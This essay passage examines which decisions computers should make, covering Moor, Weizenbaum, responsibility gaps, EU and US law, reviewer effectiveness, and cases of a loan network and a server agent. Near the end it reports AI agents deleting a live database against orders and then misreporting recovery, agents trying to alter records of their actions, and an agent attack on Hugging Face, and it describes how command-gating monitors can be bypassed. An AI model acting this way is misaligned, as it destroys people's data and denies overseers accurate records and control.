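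Moor distinguished between decisions under clear standards and decisions under fuzzy ones. A bet on a horse has a clear standard because the horse either wins or doesn't, so a bettor can be judged on results alone. A professor's grades have a fuzzy standard. Nobody can count how many of them were correct, so the professor has to justify them. Moor thought a computer could justify its decisions too. In an early evaluation of Mycin, which justified its advice by citing its rules, experts accepted 75 per cent of the recommended treatments.

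Language models make this advice harder to follow, because they can write a convincing justification for almost any decision. If a model gives an essay a B and justifies the grade well, a teacher could ask it to justify an A and a C too. If all three justifications are equally convincing, they don't show that the model grades well.

Moor then considered three rules for limiting what computers decide, and rejected each one as a general rule:

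- **Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.** A computer that told people which shoe to put on first would only annoy them. But if it diagnosed illnesses much better than doctors, the lives it saved would matter more than the doctors' wish to decide.
- **Computers should never make decisions that people make better.** Some jobs are so dull or dangerous that it may be worth accepting slightly worse decisions to spare people from doing them.
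- **Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.** Suppose computers drive much more safely than people, and accidents soar whenever passengers take over. Moor thought there would then be a persuasive case for stopping passengers from taking over.

The driving example is less radical than it sounds, because the manufacturer could still recall the cars or disable their software even if passengers could not take over the driving. Someone would also have to keep counting accidents to know whether the ban still made sense.

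The only decision Moor wanted to keep from computers was the choice of our basic goals and values and their priorities. People judge every other decision by these values and have no further standard for judging the values themselves. He thought this restriction ruled out very little, because people rarely change their basic values.

Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that nobody can keep values out of computer decisions, because the two are intertwined. Suppose a lender earns €500 on a loan that is repaid and loses €4,500 on one that isn't. It breaks even at a 10 per cent risk of default, so a program that maximises profit will refuse everyone above that level. This rule gives no weight to an applicant's need for the money, although nobody asked the program to decide how much that need should count. The lender did choose the goal, and so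 the value, as Moor could answer, but it may not have realised that it was making such a choice. With a trained network, the balance between competing goals may come from the training data without anyone choosing it.

### Weizenbaum's two objections

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became famous for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. People confided in it, which startled him. He later objected to relying on programs that nobody understands, and to giving computers certain decisions at all.

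Weizenbaum made the first objection in *Science*, where *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) contrasted two kinds of program. If the algebra program Mathlab has no bugs, a user who disputes its answer is disagreeing with a mathematical theory and can look that theory up. But governments and armed forces, Weizenbaum wrote, also relied on enormous patchworks of programming tricks with no such theory behind them, including systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams had written these systems over many years, and most of the programmers had left by the time the systems came into use.

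Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's warning that understanding might come too late, and thought this had already happened with systems that decided by rules nobody knew explicitly. Nobody could safely change the rules either, because a substantial change would probably stop the systems working. As a result, he argued, no human was responsible any longer for "what the machine says". When his father ended arguments with "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree, but he thought the Pentagon's systems had no author.

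*The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes his view that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of very robust theories. A large language model doesn't meet that condition, because its designers have a theory of how to train it but no theory that determines the right reply to a message. They can replace it far more easily than the Pentagon could replace its patchworks, and they often do, but they don't know everything that will change as a result.

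Weizenbaum did not show that these systems decided badly. His example of a disaster was a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons at once in September 1971, but a mistake in a program that people understood could have done the same.

The second objection would apply even to a system that decided well. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote that computers ought not to make judicial or psychiatric decisions. They might reach correct ones, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The computer scientist John McCarthy, reviewing the book, could not see what was wrong with a therapy program if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that lobotomies also "cure" some mental disorders, but harm patients in other ways. He feared that patients who received therapy from a machine would come to see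 themselves as objects. He set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but argued that it would learn from different experiences than ours, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns.

Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may treat people better than anyone in their own community, and a computer can be good at treating infections without having had one. This is a good answer to the claim that an outsider's reasons must be inappropriate, but it is less convincing when applied to judges. A defendant might accept that a computer would choose the same sentence as a good judge, and still think that only somebody who knows what it is like to lose years of life should impose it. Competence tests cannot settle whether defendants are owed such a judge, but they could help settle whether Weizenbaum was right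 about therapy, since researchers can ask patients how they see themselves afterwards.

Weizenbaum also wanted to reject any application that "can easily be seen to have irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Downes quotes this on his website and finds it a weak basis for deciding what scientists may do. Weizenbaum's example was automatic speech recognition. He was right that it would make mass eavesdropping easier, but it also gives deaf people live captions. Hardly any important invention would pass his test. The test makes more sense for single decisions, because an organisation can often tell which of its own decisions it cannot undo.

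### Can anyone be to blame for what nobody could predict?

Weizenbaum thought that responsibility had disappeared because people had given it up. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with learning machines nobody can fairly take it. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A maker transfers control to the user through a manual that describes what the machine will do. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold no longer behaves as any manual describes.

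One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The maker couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. The maker also couldn't have removed all such errors beforehand, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

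Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point. That point is the best reply to his argument. The maker could not have known which passenger would be left waiting, or when, but could easily have known that a lift that experiments would sometimes leave people waiting. A timer that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes would have prevented it. People are used to this kind of responsibility from owning dogs, which they are expected to keep on a lead even though they don't know whom the dog will bite.

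The reply is weaker when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm, as was arguably the case with the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, OpenAI chose to run the tests and decided how to confine its agents. Someone who runs an experiment because its results are hard to predict has more reason to prepare for bad ones.

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener separates being answerable for a harm from being to blame for it. He holds that people are answerable if they caused the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. He adapts an example from Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not at fault, but it would be callous of him to shrug it off, and the child's parents are entitled to hear from him what happened. When a driverless lorry hits someone, the programmers,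 testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have helped to cause it. Kiener therefore thinks there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people.

That difficulty is serious, because when a dozen people must all answer for an outcome, each can blame the other eleven. Kiener's account also leaves open who should pay. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) describe four separate gaps: in blame, in moral accountability, in accountability to the public, and in people's sense of a duty to prevent harm. Closing one does not close the others. For example, an insurance fund could compensate every victim without anyone explaining what went wrong.

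Blame can also fall on whoever is nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never correctly predicted her path. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault, because she had real control and misused it, but the engineers and managers who relied on one person to watch an automated car for hours had some control too.

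Courts can hold a company liable for what its system does without settling whether the designers could have predicted it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 2026, cover software. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that there was one, provided the victim shows that it is likely. The rules cover injuries and damaged property, but not losses such as a missed meeting.

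Others have considered making the machine itself responsible. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposed five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility. But a machine has no money, so somebody else would still have to pay the compensation. Moor thought that nobody can sue a computer, so people have a continuing duty to ask how competent it is and why they are using it at all.

### What the law requires

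The main European and American rules do not require designers to predict individual decisions. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess whether people are creditworthy. Article 9 requires makers to test these systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and Articles 13 and 15 require makers to declare how accurate the systems are on average.

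The rules on reproducing decisions are fairly weak. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require makers and users to keep these logs for at least six months. The Act does not list the random seed, batch sizes or exact weights that a replay may need, so a company could comply and still be unable to repeat a decision. American lenders must generally keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months, but this does not necessarily include the model.

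Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

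In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what "meaningful" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment found the customer's finances inadequate. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but stating how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If an agency claims that its method is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

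In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Under the regulation that implements it, telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. The bureau can withdraw such guidance quickly, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025, but lenders' duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

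Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their outputs, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. When police use a system to identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

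Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028. It is less clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes practical effect, because the article is outside the chapter on high-risk duties but depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system. The GDPR and the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already apply.

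American policy on autonomous weapons also relies on human judgement, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement in advance by choosing where and when to activate a weapon. The directive also requires realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt, and new tests if learning changes how the weapon operates. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. One exception is for supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast for a person to respond to individually, such as a salvo of missiles. Wiener's worry about time is greatest for these systems, but the ship could be lost if they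 had to wait for a person.

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Rules on oversight assume a person who reviews a machine's decisions will notice the bad ones. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this with students in a simple flight simulator. Some had only the instruments, while others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report something the instruments showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those with only the instruments.

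Experts can also be misled by a system's wrong suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. All the radiologists could check the suggestions against the images.

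A reviewer can also replace a right decision with a wrong one. Suppose that a system is wrong in a share e of cases, and that the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but also overturns a share f of its correct decisions. The share of wrong decisions after the review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Reviewing a system's decisions reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of correct decisions the reviewer overturns. If the system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who corrects half of these errors but overturns 2 per cent of the correct decisions raises the number of errors from 20 to about 30. The more accurate the system is, the fewer correct decisions a reviewer can overturn before the review adds more errors than it removes.

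Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the system, and to worsen them when the system was better. These averages cover many different tasks, and most participants had little at stake. Still, they suggest that having people supervise a system that is better than they are may make its decisions worse.

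Time is a further problem. In July 2026, He and co-authors examined software, where AI systems can write code faster than people can review it. Suppose an engineer can carefully review 300 lines an hour and an agent writes 3,000. After an eight-hour day, the engineer has reviewed 2,400 lines and has 21,600 left, another nine days' work. The company can hire nine more engineers, slow the agent down, accept most of the code unread, or leave part of the checking to automatic tests and another AI system.

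Sometimes no expert is available to review a system's decisions. One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells and is meant for places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose.

The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are unable to do what most of the policies require. He feared that such policies make it easier to adopt flawed systems and then blame the overseer. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. This extends Moor's demand for demonstrated competence from machines to their reviewers. An agency could test its reviewers by adding known errors to the decisions they review and counting how many they find.

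### Refusing a loan

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on 10,000 loan applications a day. One applicant asks for €8,000, and the network rejects her application because it estimates that her risk of default is above the 10 per cent limit.

The bank can check this decision before it takes effect, since waiting a day does little harm. Checking every application, at five minutes each, would take more than 100 full-time staff. Six people could check the 500 applications closest to the limit, where the network's decisions are least certain, but they would miss some of the worst mistakes. For example, if a clerk leaves a zero off an applicant's income, her estimated risk may be far above the limit, and nobody will check it. The bank would do better to let applicants see and correct their data, and to check a random sample of clear refusals as well.

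The bank can reverse a refusal by offering the loan later. By then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and paying 20 per cent instead of 8 would cost her up to €960 more in the first year. If she never learns of the mistake, nobody will reverse the refusal. A wrong approval is harder to undo, because the borrower may have spent the money.

The bank can easily replay the decision if it has kept the network and her data. It can then change one fact at a time to find out what would have led to an approval, which may satisfy the European court. It can probably also give the main reasons that American law requires. But if a simple, interpretable model does as well on this data, the bank has little reason to use a network it cannot follow.

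The bank is accountable for the refusal because it chose the network, the limit and the checks. If it relied heavily on a score bought from a credit agency, the agency may be accountable too. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score can itself count as an automated decision.

None of this would satisfy Weizenbaum if he thought that a bank should judge an applicant only as a whole person. But banks used written scoring rules long before they had neural networks, and a loan officer who considers the whole person may be swayed by the applicant's accent. If the bank meets its duties and checks for discrimination, the case for letting the network decide seems good.

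### Letting an agent act on live systems

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its servers and asks it to keep them running. One night a disk is nearly full, and the agent decides to delete 40,000 files that look like old backups but are the only copies of the company's invoices.

The network at the bank can only approve or refuse, but the agent can type any command that the servers accept. If it issues 2,000 commands a day and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals take almost 17 hours. A program could instead hold back only commands that delete data, spend money, change somebody's access or send information outside the company. If those make up 1 per cent of the total, a person can review them in ten minutes. The deletion would be among them, but the person would still have to find out what the files were, and the agent's description might be wrong. A series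 of harmless-looking commands could also get past the program. For instance, the agent might shorten how long the servers keep old copies, and the servers would then remove the copies without a command to delete them.

Reversing the deletion depends on how the company set up its servers, not on how well it understands the agent. If deleted files stay for 30 days in a separate store that the agent cannot access, an engineer can restore them. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it not to change anything, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. No backup can reverse what an agent does outside a company's own systems, such as sending customers' details to a stranger or breaking into somebody else's server.

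To replay the decision, the company would need a record of everything the agent read, because the disk no longer contains the same files. The record has to be kept where the agent cannot change it, since some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of what they had done. An explanation would be harder to get. The agent may have written that it was removing redundant backups, but that doesn't explain why it made the mistake. Engineers could replay the session with different file names to see whether the names misled the agent. That might take days, so it could only help to prevent later mistakes.

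The company that gave the agent access should be responsible for the loss, and it may have a claim against the agent's developer if the developer promised that the agent would not delete anything without approval. The two companies can divide the cost by contract, but that contract does not bind an outsider whose server the agent attacks. The outsider never agreed to take part and may not know whom to ask for compensation.

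The agent is therefore much less suited than the loan network to deciding alone, even though both may be neural networks that nobody can follow. The company can narrow this difference by limiting what the agent can do. If the agent can only restart programs and move files to a store that keeps them for 30 days, it may be just as hard to understand, but an engineer can list on one page nearly everything it could get wrong.
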